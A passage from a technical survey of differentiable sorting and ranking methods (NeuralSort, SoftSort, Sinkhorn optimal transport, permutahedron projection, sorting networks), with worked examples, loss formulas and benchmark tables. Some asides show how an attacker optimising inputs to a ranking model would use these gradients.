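The exact sort inside the formula does no harm, because sorted values, unlike ranks, have useful slopes. For position 1, the distances are 0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the weights at temperature 1 are 0.59, 0.22 and 0.20. The full matrices are close except in the last row:

| Position | NeuralSort weights on A, B, C | SoftSort weights on A, B, C |
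|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.59, 0.22, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.16, 0.44, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.44, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.46, 0.51 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.45 |
| Column sums | 0.79, 1.13, 1.08 | 0.90, 1.06, 1.04 |

NeuralSort almost excludes A from last place because its entries also depend on the scores that lie between two items, whereas SoftSort uses only the distance between the two items' scores. On lists of 4,000 items, SoftSort ran about six times as fast as the original NeuralSort code, but much of the difference came from how the code was written. After Prillo and Eisenschlos optimised NeuralSort as well, it took 80% longer than SoftSort on a CPU and 40% longer on a GPU. Both methods build an $n\times n$ matrix, so memory limits the length of the list.

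Prillo and Eisenschlos argue that column sums of 1 are not central to sorting. That is reasonable if the goal is to fill positions, but the column sums matter for recovering ranks. Multiplying the transposed matrix by the positions 1, 2 and 3 gives each item's average position only if the weights in that item's column sum to 1. With NeuralSort at temperature 0.5, this calculation gives A a rank of 0.97, which is below the minimum possible rank of 1.

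### Sorting as optimal transport

Cuturi and colleagues build in the column condition by treating sorting as an assignment problem. They place $n$ ordered targets on a line and match each score to its own target in the way that minimizes the total mismatch, such as the sum of squared distances. This matching pairs the highest score with the highest target, the second highest with the next, and so on, so the order of the scores can be read from it.

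In the running example, the rescaled scores are 1 for A, 0.09 for B and 0 for C, and the targets for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.5 and 0. B and C are both closest to the target for position 3, but only one of them can be assigned to it. Assigning B to position 2 and C to position 3 gives a total squared distance of 0.167, while swapping them gives 0.258.

This matching still jumps when scores cross. Cuturi and colleagues therefore let each item split its weight across several positions, and add an entropy term that rewards spreading the weight out. Scaled so that every item and every position has a total weight of 1, the problem is

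$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}(\log P_{ij}-1),$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the cost of sending item $i$ to position $j$. The strength $\varepsilon$ acts as the temperature. The solution always has the form $P_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\,v_j$, which leaves only the multipliers $u_i$ and $v_j$ to find.

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by repeated rescaling. It starts with the table of values $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, divides each row by its sum, then divides each column by its sum, and repeats both steps until all the sums are close to 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first row step leaves position 3 with a total weight of 1.75 and position 2 with only 0.32, because B and C both favour position 3. Later steps even this out, and the algorithm converges to this plan:

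| Item | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.605 | 0.387 | 2.38 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.386 | 0.613 | 2.61 |

An item's soft rank is the average of the positions, weighted by the entries in its row. Averaging the scores with the weights in each column gives the soft sorted values 1.99, 0.97 and 0.94. These add up to 3.9, as the original scores do, whereas the values from NeuralSort at temperature 1 add up to 3.69.

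Every rescaling step is differentiable, so automatic differentiation can compute gradients through the whole loop. A smaller $\varepsilon$ needs more iterations, though Cuturi and colleagues rarely needed more than 100. They first squash the scores into the range from 0 to 1, so the same $\varepsilon$ (usually 0.01 or 0.001) works whatever the original scale. There can also be fewer targets than items, as in some top-k methods.

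### The handwritten-number benchmark

Grover and colleagues introduced a test since used to evaluate all three methods. Each input is a set of $n$ images, each showing a four-digit number made from handwritten digits. A network scores each image, and the training loss compares the soft matrix with the true permutation matrix. The training labels give only the correct order of the images, not their numeric values.

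With five images, NeuralSort recovered the whole order in 83.7% of test cases, against 3.8% for a baseline that used Sinkhorn scaling. The baseline differs from the method of Cuturi and colleagues, which also uses Sinkhorn scaling, because its network produced a row of $n$ numbers for each image instead of a single score, so its matrix was not constrained to represent an ordering.

Cuturi and colleagues then reported a small lead for optimal transport, which Prillo and Eisenschlos reversed for the longer lists by tuning NeuralSort better. The figures are shares of lists with every item in the right place, after 100 passes through the training data:

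| Method | Who ran it | 5 images | 15 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSort | Cuturi and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.097 |
| Optimal transport | Cuturi and colleagues | 0.811 | 0.126 |
| NeuralSort | Prillo and Eisenschlos | 0.797 | 0.253 |
| SoftSort | Prillo and Eisenschlos | 0.796 | 0.256 |

Prillo and Eisenschlos raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.005 and used temperatures of 128 and 1,024, while the earlier work had gone no higher than 16. On 15 images, these settings improved NeuralSort far more than switching between any of the methods did. Prillo and Eisenschlos did not retune optimal transport, so the table doesn't show that it is worse.

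### Soft matrices inside NDCG

A search engine's training data usually has relevance grades but no single correct order, since documents with the same grade can go either way. PiRank and NeuralNDCG therefore don't compare the soft matrix with a true one. They use it to sort the gains, and then compute NDCG as usual:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{NDCG}}@k=\frac{1}{\text{largest possible DCG@}k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(\hat P g)_i}{\log_2(1+i)},$$

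where $g$ is the column of gains. Stopping at position $k$ means using only the first $k$ rows, so there is no need for the second sigmoid that ApproxNDCG requires.

Items A, B and C have gains of 3, 1 and 0. With the NeuralSort matrix at temperature 1, position 1 receives 0.61 × 3 + 0.22 × 1 = 2.05, and the other two positions receive 0.93 and 0.53. The total is 3.51 instead of the true 4. A's column sums to only 0.79, so part of its gain is lost. The resulting NDCG is 0.800, while the exact value is 1.

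PiRank does not correct this leak, but Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski do in NeuralNDCG. In their six-document example, soft sorting at temperature 1 reduces the sum of the relevance labels from 14 to 13.78. They warn that such distortions make the loss behave oddly near the points where the true NDCG jumps, so they apply Sinkhorn scaling to the NeuralSort matrix before using it. In the running example, this scaling changes the sorted gains to 2.32, 1.12 and 0.56, which add up to 4, and raises the NDCG to 0.911.

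Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski trained the same small transformer with each of several losses on two collections of search queries, Web30K and Istella, whose documents have grades from 0 to 4. They also tried a transposed version of their loss, which averages the discounts for each document instead of the gains for each position. These are the test results for NDCG at 10, in per cent, with losses computed over the full list:

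| Loss | Web30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG | 53.46 | 70.55 |
| NeuralNDCG, transposed | 53.49 | 70.53 |
| LambdaRank | 53.47 | 71.09 |
| ApproxNDCG | 50.90 | 67.94 |

Both versions of NeuralNDCG beat ApproxNDCG by more than two points, but neither has a meaningful lead over the much older LambdaRank. The transposed version also gives a rough idea of the noise. Once the Sinkhorn scaling has converged, it computes the same sum as the other version in a different order, but their Istella results differ by 0.34 points with a training cutoff at position 10, so differences of that size between other losses mean little. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski also chose the temperatures of NeuralNDCG and ApproxNDCG by their results on the test set, which favours both over losses without a temperature.

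Swezey and colleagues compared PiRank with other losses on Web30K and a Yahoo collection. They used a three-layer network, lists of up to 200 documents and a training cutoff at position 10. On Web30K, NDCG at 10 was 44.6% for PiRank, 43.4% for ApproxNDCG and 42.6% for LambdaRank. Training NeuralSort to match a permutation matrix gave 43.1%, so placing the matrix inside NDCG added 1.5 points. On the Yahoo data, PiRank beat ApproxNDCG by only 0.3 points.

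The cutoff may explain much of PiRank's advantage over LambdaRank. With a cutoff at 10, swapping two documents below position 10 doesn't change NDCG, so LambdaRank gives such pairs no weight. In the experiment by Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, the same cutoff reduced LambdaRank's result on Web30K from 53.47 to 51.34, a loss about as large as PiRank's lead.

PiRank also has a version for very long lists. Like a merge sort, it splits the list into blocks, soft-sorts each block and then soft-sorts the results together, but it keeps only the top few entries from each block. With three levels of merging, the computation grows roughly as $n^{4/3}$ instead of $n^2$. Swezey and colleagues measured the time saved on synthetic data, but the benchmark results above come from the version with a single level.

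### Blended items and learned rewards

In the benchmark, Swezey and colleagues used straight-through training at a temperature of 1,000, so the reported loss was the exact NDCG, while the gradient came from a heavily blended matrix. Using the hard matrix for the loss does not affect training for NDCG, because the formula is linear in the matrix and has the same gradient at the hard matrix as at the soft one. Linearity also gives a blended item a clear meaning. If position 1 holds 61% of A and 22% of B, its gain is the average gain of a position filled at random with those probabilities.

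The meaning is less clear when a neural network scores the sorted list. Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *RewardRank*, train a ranker this way. They first train a reward model on logged lists to predict whether a user will click on or buy anything. This model sees the whole list, so it can learn, for example, that shoppers dislike rows of near-identical products. They then freeze it and train a ranker to maximise its output. Between the two models they place a SoftSort matrix, which blends the items' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them):

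$$\hat e_k=\sum_{j}\hat P_{kj}\,e_j.$$

The reward model takes $\hat e_1,\hat e_2,\ldots$ as the items in positions 1, 2 and so on. These inputs are mixtures, such as 59% A, 22% B and 20% C, which no real list contains and the reward model was not trained on.

A soft permutation matrix can let a ranker raise its predicted reward through errors that the reward model makes only on blended inputs. Suppose a red phone case and a blue one each earn a predicted reward of 0.3 in first place, but the midpoint of their embeddings earns 0.6. The ranker can reach that midpoint by giving both cases the same score. When the shop then sorts the list, only one case takes first place, and it earns 0.3.

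Blending can also create false duplicates. In the SoftSort matrix above, positions 2 and 3 hold (0.16, 0.44, 0.40) and (0.15, 0.40, 0.45), which are almost the same mixture. A reward model that penalises similar neighbours would penalise this list even if B and C are nothing alike.

Bhatt and colleagues only hypothesise that maximising the reward of blended lists will produce good real ones, but their tests measure results on lists sorted in the ordinary way, and those results support the hypothesis. In the first test, a click model based on logs from the search engine Baidu simulates the user. In the second, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulates a shopper looking at lists of Amazon products.

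| Ranker | Chance of at least one click | Share of lists with a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.475 | 0.497 |
| PG-rank with a learned reward | 0.501 | 0.489 |
| PiRank | 0.525 | 0.528 |
| RewardRank | 0.536 | 0.561 |

The best possible order would score 0.553 in the click test, so RewardRank closes a good part of the gap between PiRank and that optimum. PG-rank is a better comparison for judging the soft matrix, because Bhatt and colleagues also gave it a learned reward. It samples whole orderings instead of blending items, so its reward model scores only real lists, yet it did worse and took more than twice as long to train. Any harm from blending was evidently smaller than the harm from noisy sampling. The click result also stayed between 0.530 and 0.533 as the SoftSort temperature varied from 0.1 to 1.0, which suggests that the ranker didn't depend on heavy blends.

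Both tests favour RewardRank in one respect, because the simulated user that grades the lists also supplied the reward model's training data. Another test avoids this by using real Baidu clicks for training and human relevance labels for grading. In that test, RewardRank reached a DCG@5 of 5.83, against 5.45 for LambdaRank and 5.23 for PiRank.

Straight-through training would give the reward model only real lists, because the forward pass would use the hard matrix. This would change the gradient, unlike with NDCG, because a neural network's slope at a real list differs from its slope at a blend. The gradient would still be approximate, combining the reward model's slope at the hard list with the derivatives of a soft matrix that the forward pass never used. An attacker who optimises an input through a soft sort and a second model faces the same choice between a soft and a hard matrix in the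 forward pass, and either way has to re-sort the list exactly to check whether the attack worked.

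## Soft ranks by projection onto the permutahedron

A soft permutation matrix for a list of 10,000 items has 100 million entries, although many losses depend only on the 10,000 ranks. Blondel and colleagues avoid the matrix by smoothing the ranks directly. Their method is fast and exact, but its gradient can become zero.

### Ranking as a linear program

The sum of each item's score times its rank is smallest when the highest score has rank 1, the next highest has rank 2, and so on. In the running example, where A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the correct ranks give 2.0 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7. Swapping B and C gives 6.8, and every other order gives more.

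Ranking is therefore a search for the ordering with the smallest total. To make the search continuous, Blondel and colleagues also allow weighted averages of orderings. The set of all orderings of the numbers 1 to $n$ and all their weighted averages is called the permutahedron, written $\mathcal P$ here. For three items it is a flat hexagon with the six orderings at its corners, and the coordinates of every point in it add up to 6. The ranks are

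$$r(s)=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_i s_i\,y_i.$$

This is a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum over a region with flat sides. Such a problem always has a solution at a corner, so allowing averages does not change the answer. The solution also still doesn't respond to most small changes in the scores. They tilt the objective slightly but leave the same corner lowest, until the solution jumps to another corner.

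### A penalty that moves the solution off the corner

Blondel and colleagues add a quadratic penalty with strength $\varepsilon$, which acts as the temperature:

$$r_\varepsilon(s)=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_i s_i\,y_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i y_i^2=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal P}\ \Big\|\,y-\Big(-\frac{s}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big\|^2.$$

The penalty is equal at all corners and lowest at the centre, (2, 2, 2) for three items, so it pulls the solution inwards. Completing the square gives the second form, in which the soft ranks are the point of the permutahedron nearest to $-s/\varepsilon$. Finding that point is called a projection.

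At strength 1, the point to project is (−2, −1, −0.9). Adding 3.3 to each coordinate moves it into the plane of the hexagon at (1.3, 2.3, 2.4). This point is inside the hexagon, so it is the projection. At strength 0.5, the same kind of shift gives (0.6, 2.6, 2.8), which is outside the hexagon because no rank can be below 1. The nearest point of the hexagon is (1, 2.4, 2.6), on an edge. At strength 0.1, the shifted point is (−5, 5, 6), and the nearest point is the corner (1, 2, 3).

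| Strength | Soft ranks of A, B, C | Position in the hexagon | Items with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3, 2.3, 2.4 | interior | A, B and C |
| 0.5 | 1, 2.4, 2.6 | edge | B and C |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | corner | none |

In the interior, changing any score moves the projected point. On the edge, the point can only move along it, where A's rank is always 1. At a corner, the point does not move.

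### Computing the projection

Projecting onto a shape with $n!$ corners sounds expensive, but it reduces to a sort followed by a simple averaging procedure. Several earlier works had noted this, including *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019). The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the scores by $-\varepsilon$ and sort the results in descending order, which puts the lowest score first.
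2. Subtract the target ranks $n, n-1, \ldots, 1$.
3. Replace these differences with the closest sequence that never increases. This step is called isotonic regression.
4. Subtract the new sequence from the sorted values of step 1, and undo the sort.

Without step 3, step 4 would simply return the target ranks, so all the smoothing comes from the isotonic regression. The pool adjacent violators algorithm, or PAV, solves it exactly. PAV starts with every item in its own block. Whenever a block's value is lower than the next block's value, PAV merges the two blocks and gives every item in them the average, then checks the merged block against its neighbours. At strength 0.5, the steps are:

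| Item | Score divided by −0.5 | Target rank | Difference | After pooling | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1.8 | 3 | −4.8 | −4.4 | 2.6 |
| B | −2.0 | 2 | −4.0 | −4.4 | 2.4 |
| A | −4.0 | 1 | −5.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 |

The differences for C and B are in the wrong order, so PAV pools them. A's difference is lower than theirs, so A stays alone. At strength 1, the differences are −3.9, −3.0 and −3.0. Pooling the first two gives −3.45, which is still below −3.0, so PAV pools all three at −3.3.

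An item's soft rank is the average target rank of its block, plus the gap between the block's average score and the item's score, divided by the strength. For C at strength 0.5, this is 2.5 + (0.95 − 0.9)/0.5 = 2.6. An item alone in its block has a soft rank equal to its exact rank.

Sorting takes time proportional to $n\log n$. PAV takes time proportional to $n$, because each merge removes one block, so there are at most $n-1$ merges. Memory also grows in proportion to $n$, since the program stores only a few lists of that length. Paulus and colleagues measured about 420 kB for a forward and backward pass through the related soft sort on 4,096 values, the lowest of the six soft methods they compared. A single-precision $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix would take 67 MB.

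Swapping the two inputs gives the soft sort, which projects the scaled positions onto the permutahedron of the scores. Neither operation produces a permutation matrix, so the method can't sort the items' gains or embeddings by their scores. It can still supply soft ranks to formulas such as ApproxNDCG.

### The backward pass

Differentiating the Sinkhorn method usually means going back through every rescaling step, but Blondel and colleagues need only the final blocks. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to item $i$'s soft rank, and let $\bar g$ be the average of these derivatives over the item's block. The derivative of the loss with respect to the item's score is then

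$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(g_i-\bar g).$$

The backward pass only subtracts block averages and takes time proportional to $n$. If an item is alone in its block, its value equals the block average, so its gradient is exactly zero.

Suppose an attacker minimises C's soft rank at strength 0.5. The derivatives $g$ for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 1, and the average over the block of B and C is 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. In the product-photo attack, the gradient with respect to the two pixels is (−2, 1), so PGD takes the same steps as before.

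### Exact ranks come with a zero gradient

Blondel and colleagues prove that the soft ranks equal the hard ranks whenever

$$\varepsilon\le\min_i\,\big(s_{[i]}-s_{[i+1]}\big),$$

that is, whenever the strength is no larger than the smallest gap between adjacent scores. They present this as a point in the method's favour. But below that limit every item is alone in its block, so no item has a gradient.

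A strength of 0.1 is the boundary case in the running example, because the gap between B and C is also 0.1. This makes the differences for C and B both −12. If PAV pools only violators, every gradient is zero, as in the table above. If it also pools ties, the software returns a non-zero gradient. The soft rank has a kink at this point, with different slopes on its two sides. Below 0.1, the gradient is zero whether or not PAV pools ties.

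As the strength falls towards this limit, the gradient gets steeper and then drops abruptly to zero. The slope of C's soft rank with respect to its own score is −0.67 at strength 1, −1 at 0.5, −4.5 at 0.11 and 0 at 0.09. A sum of sigmoids keeps a tiny slope at low temperatures, but here the slope is exactly zero, so PGD has no sign to follow.

The useful range of strengths depends on how the scores are spaced. A's score is 1.0 above B's, but A joins the block of B and C at a strength of only 0.7. The block's average score is 1.05 below A's and its average rank is 1.5 places after A's, which gives 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. If the scores are evenly spaced, no strength pools only part of the list. For example, 1,000 scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have gaps of about 0.001. Strengths below that gap give exact ranks without a gradient, and strengths above it pool the whole list.

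Once the whole list is in one block, the soft ranks are a linear function of the scores. They have a gradient everywhere, but an item's soft rank has the same derivative with respect to every rival's score. At strength 1, a small increase in A's score has the same effect on C's soft rank as an equal increase in B's, although C is 1.1 behind A and only 0.1 behind B.

### The entropic penalty and smoother variants

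Blondel and colleagues also offer an entropic penalty. It exponentiates the ranks and scores, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance, and takes a logarithm at the end. The method still uses PAV, but the value of a block becomes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of an average.

| Strength | Quadratic soft ranks | Entropic soft ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30, 2.30, 2.40 | 1.50, 2.50, 2.60 |
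| 0.5 | 1, 2.40, 2.60 | 1, 2.52, 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The entropic ranks no longer add up to 6. Their gradient subtracts a weighted average over the block, with more weight on lower-scoring items. At strength 1, C's soft rank rises by 0.40 for each unit added to B's score and by 0.15 for each unit added to A's. With the quadratic penalty, both figures are 0.33. C's entropic rank is therefore more sensitive to B, the item closer to it in score, but only because B scores lower than A.

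The exactness condition is the same for both penalties, so the entropic version also loses its gradient below the smallest gap. In optimal transport, by contrast, an entropy term spreads some weight over every position. Paulus and colleagues propose SmoothSort, a variant of the projection that is smooth everywhere and links all the items. Its computing time grows with $n^2$, and it and optimal transport were the slowest methods they tested.

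*Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* (Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2023) removes the kinks by replacing the squares in the penalty with a power between 1 and 2, such as 4/3. This version still pools items into blocks, so the transition at the limit becomes smooth but the region beyond it stays flat.

### A differentiable Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the model's ranks $r$ and the reference ranks $r^*$. Without ties, both lists contain the numbers 1 to $n$, so both have the mean $(n+1)/2$ and the same sum of squared deviations, $V=n(n^2-1)/12$. Expanding the squared differences gives

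$$\sum_i(r_i-r_i^*)^2=2V(1-\rho),$$

which is the usual short formula for $\rho$, rearranged. Since $V$ is fixed, maximising the correlation is the same as minimising the squared differences. Blondel and colleagues therefore replace the model's ranks with soft ranks and minimise

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_i\big(r_i^*-r_{\varepsilon,i}(s)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the reference order is A, C, B, so the reference ranks of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 2. At strength 0.5, the soft ranks are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, and the gradient of the loss is 0 for A, 1.2 for B and −1.2 for C. Gradient descent correctly lowers B's score and raises C's. At strength 0.05, the soft ranks are exactly 1, 2 and 3, and the gradient is zero even though the model's order is wrong and its Spearman correlation with the reference is only 0.5.

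Soft ranks are usually closer together than the numbers 1 to $n$, so the short formula for the correlation no longer holds. With A, B, C as the reference order and a strength of 1, the formula gives 0.865, while the Pearson correlation between the soft ranks and the reference ranks is 0.904. *Differential rank preservation manifold learning* (2026), which presents a method for drawing complex data in fewer dimensions, uses the Pearson form for this reason.

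The Pearson form has a weakness of its own. When all items share one block, the soft ranks are a linear function of the scores. This rescaling doesn't change the correlation, so the loss measures the correlation of the raw scores. The documentation for *Torchsort*, a PyTorch version of the method, gives an example with predictions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and targets 5, 6, 7, 8, 7. The result is 0.832, which is the Pearson correlation of the raw numbers. Their Spearman correlation is 0.821.

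Researchers now use these losses in different fields. *RaCo* (2026) trains a network to give matching points in two photographs similar soft ranks. *GRAFT* (Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao, 2026) trains a model to order patients by survival time and calibrates its survival estimates in a separate step. An attack on image-quality scorers also uses the operator.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train a reward model for robots from human ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They take one recorded behaviour from each rating class, soft-rank the predicted rewards and minimise the squared difference from the ratings. They prove that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those consistent with the ratings. The main proof assumes that the soft ranks equal the hard ranks, which is also the condition under which the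 gradient can vanish, so it doesn't show that gradient descent will find one of these reward functions. In their experiments the method matched or beat other ways of learning from ratings and preferences, so the gradient was evidently large enough for training.

The original software, *fast soft sort*, gives the largest value rank $n$ by default, while the paper gives it rank 1. An attacker who tries to promote an item by minimising its rank in the software, without first negating the scores, will push it down the list.

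### Speed and accuracy in experiments

To measure speed, Blondel and colleagues ranked batches of 128 random lists with between 100 and 5,000 items each. With gradient computation enabled, optimal transport ran out of GPU memory at 1,000 items and the sigmoid method at 2,500. The projection handled every length, with a negligible effect on its running time.

The advantage was smaller on short lists. In an image-classification test on CIFAR-100, the program ranked 100 class scores for each image, and the loss penalised the network when the correct class did not rank first. These are the times for 600 passes through the training data:

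| Soft rank | Training time |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid comparisons | 16 hours |
| Projection, quadratic | 21 hours |
| Projection, entropic | 23 hours |
| Optimal transport | 29 hours |

The sigmoid method was fastest because a GPU efficiently compares 100 scores in parallel, while Blondel and colleagues ran PAV on the CPU. Sander and colleagues explain that PAV can be slow on a GPU because it updates its list one element at a time, and they propose an iterative alternative. *Torchsort* includes a GPU version of PAV that, according to its documentation, performs well on lists of up to about 2,000 items.

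The projection and optimal transport had similar accuracy in the classification test. Both slightly outperformed the standard cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the sigmoid method did not.

Blondel and colleagues tested the differentiable Spearman loss on 21 datasets in which each example comes with a complete ranking of labels. They trained linear models with the soft-rank layer and compared them with models that fitted the raw scores directly to the reference ranks. By their count, the quadratic layer improved the Spearman correlation on 15 datasets, made little difference on 4 and reduced it on 2. The largest gain was from 0.70 to 0.77 on the housing dataset, where results varied by about 0.03. On iris the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but results varied by more than the gain. Correlations under the two penalties never differed by more than 0.02, so this test gives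 little reason to prefer one to the other.

Blondel and colleagues did not need to tune the regularization strength in the label-ranking test, because halving a linear model's weights and bias has the same effect on the soft ranks as doubling the strength. They had to tune it in the classification test, after squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1. An attacker can't change the target model's weights, so they have to choose a strength that suits the gaps between the scores the model produces.

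## Sorting networks, random perturbation and trained sorters

The projection method expresses ranking as an optimisation problem and smooths that problem. Another approach smooths each comparison in a sorting algorithm. Some methods run the exact sort on slightly different scores and derive a gradient from the outputs, and one method trains a neural network to predict the ranks.

### Soft swaps

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps on a set of wires, one per item. Each step compares the values on two wires and puts the larger on the upper wire and the smaller on the lower one. For three items, comparing wires 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any input. Unlike quicksort, a sorting network sets in advance which wires to compare, so a program can smooth each step separately.

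Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision*, replace the maximum and minimum in each step with weighted averages. With $\sigma$ for the logistic sigmoid and $\tau$ for the temperature, the values $a$ and $b$ become

$$\widetilde{\max}(a,b)=a\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{a-b}{\tau}\right)+b\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{b-a}{\tau}\right),\qquad \widetilde{\min}(a,b)=a\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{b-a}{\tau}\right)+b\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{a-b}{\tau}\right).$$

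In the running example, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.9. At temperature 0.1, the sigmoid of their gap is 0.731. The upper wire receives 0.731 × 1.0 + 0.269 × 0.9 = 0.973, and the lower wire receives 0.927. The total is still 1.9, but the gap has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.046.

The same weights form a small matrix, in which the upper wire now holds 73% of B and 27% of C. Multiplying the matrices of all the steps gives a soft permutation matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1. For A, B and C, the three steps give soft ranks of 1.00, 2.27 and 2.73. Summing pairwise sigmoids gave the same values at this temperature, because only one pair of scores is close.

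### Depth and cost

Steps that use different wires can run at the same time, as one layer. The odd-even network compares neighbouring wires, using the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), ... in one layer and (2, 3), (4, 5), ... in the next. An item moves at most one place per layer, so $n$ items need $n$ layers. The bitonic network works more like a merge sort. It sorts two halves in opposite directions and merges them by comparing items half a list apart. The whole network needs only $\log_2 n\,(\log_2 n+1)/2$ layers, but its standard form requires $n$ to be a power of two.

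Petersen and colleagues measured the time and memory for a forward and backward pass on a GPU:

| Items | Odd-even layers | Bitonic layers | Odd-even time, memory | Bitonic time, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 15 | 7.4 µs, 315 kB | 3.5 µs, 152 kB |
| 128 | 128 | 28 | 493 µs, 20.2 MB | 97 µs, 4.1 MB |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 55 | 660 ms, 4.9 GB | 15 ms, 549 MB |

Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, which takes time proportional to $n^3$ for the odd-even network and $n^2(\log n)^2$ for the bitonic one. An attacker who needs only soft ranks can avoid these multiplications by passing the positions 1 to $n$ through the layers from last to first. For 1,024 items, the bitonic network then needs 28,160 soft swaps and no matrix.

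Depth also affects the gradient because close values blend a little more at each layer. Pairs that are far apart supply almost no gradient. To reduce both problems, Petersen and colleagues transform each gap $x$ into $x/|x|^{0.25}$ before applying the sigmoid, which enlarges gaps below 1 and shrinks gaps above 1. At temperature 0.1, B's weight on the upper wire rises from 0.73 to 0.86. With the odd-even network, the transformation raised the share of correctly placed images from 61.5% to 69.1% on sets of 32 images of handwritten numbers.

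### Gradients with the wrong sign

In an exact sort, raising one score never lowers any of the sorted values. A logistic soft swap breaks this rule. Suppose B's score rises while C stays at 0.9, so the exact minimum is always 0.9:

| B's score | Logistic soft minimum | Monotonic soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| 1.1 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| 1.2 | 0.914 | 0.925 |
| 1.5 | 0.901 | 0.925 |

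In the logistic column, raising B's score lowers the soft minimum, with a derivative of −0.09 at a score of 1.2. If a higher value on the lower wire would reduce the loss, gradient descent will lower B's score, even though lowering a score can't increase any value in an exact sort. The distorted value then enters the comparisons in the next layer.

*Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2022) traces the fault to the tail of the sigmoid. The soft minimum exceeds C's score by the gap times the weight that B keeps on the lower wire. With the logistic sigmoid, this weight shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually falls as the gap grows. If the weight shrank more slowly than one over the gap, the product would grow without limit. To keep the product from falling and the error bounded, the weight has to shrink like one over the gap, so the slope of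 the sigmoid has to shrink like one over the gap squared.

Of the sigmoids with this property and a given maximum slope $\beta$, one has the smallest possible error:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{1}{16\beta x} & \beta x<-\tfrac14\\[4pt] \beta x+\tfrac12 & |\beta x|\le\tfrac14\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{1}{16\beta x} & \beta x>\tfrac14.\end{cases}$$

The last column of the table uses this function with $\beta=2.5$, the steepest slope of the logistic curve at temperature 0.1. Its error per swap never exceeds $1/(16\beta)$, or 0.025 here. The limit for the logistic function is about $0.07/\beta$. Two other monotonic choices, based on the arctangent and on $x/(1+|x|)$, have limits of about $0.10/\beta$ and $0.25/\beta$.

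The total error across layers is at most the number of layers times the error per swap. At $\beta=2.5$, this bound for 32 items is 0.8 with the odd-even network and 0.375 with the bitonic network. Accordingly, the best steepness in the experiments depended on the number of layers rather than the number of items.

When two scores are far apart, a monotonic swap is less accurate than a logistic one, because its error stays at its limit while the logistic error disappears. But the monotonic sigmoid's long tail also preserves the gradient. At the gap of 1.1 between A and C, its slope is 0.021, over a hundred times the logistic slope of 0.0002. An attacker whose item is far behind its rivals could also use this sigmoid in the ordinary sum of pairwise comparisons.

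### Exact values with a soft gradient

Even a monotonic swap changes the values that pass through it. If B and C went through the same logistic swap three times at temperature 0.1, their gap would shrink from 0.1 to 0.046, 0.010 and 0.0005. *Generalized Neural Sorting Networks with Error-Free Differentiable Swap Functions* (Kim, Yoon and Cho, 2023) proves that repeated swaps eventually make the two values equal, so each ends up wrong by half the original gap.

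The error-free swap uses straight-through training at every comparison. The forward pass outputs the exact minimum and maximum, so the resulting matrix moves whole items instead of blending them. "Error-free" describes only these forward values, because the gradient still comes from the soft swap.

Kim and colleagues also changed the training loss. They kept the usual cross-entropy between the soft matrix and the true one, and added the squared distance between the inputs in predicted order and the inputs in true order. In preliminary tests, cross-entropy on the hard matrix made results worse.

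### Results on four-digit numbers

These methods use the same handwritten-number benchmark as the soft permutation matrices. The table gives the percentage of lists in exactly the right order after 200,000 training steps. Every row uses the same small convolutional network and an odd-even sorting network.

| Swap | 5 images | 9 images | 15 images | 32 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 77.2 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
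| Logistic with transformed gaps | 83.4 | 56.3 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Monotonic, arctangent | 84.9 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Monotonic, smallest error | 85.0 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 1.4 |
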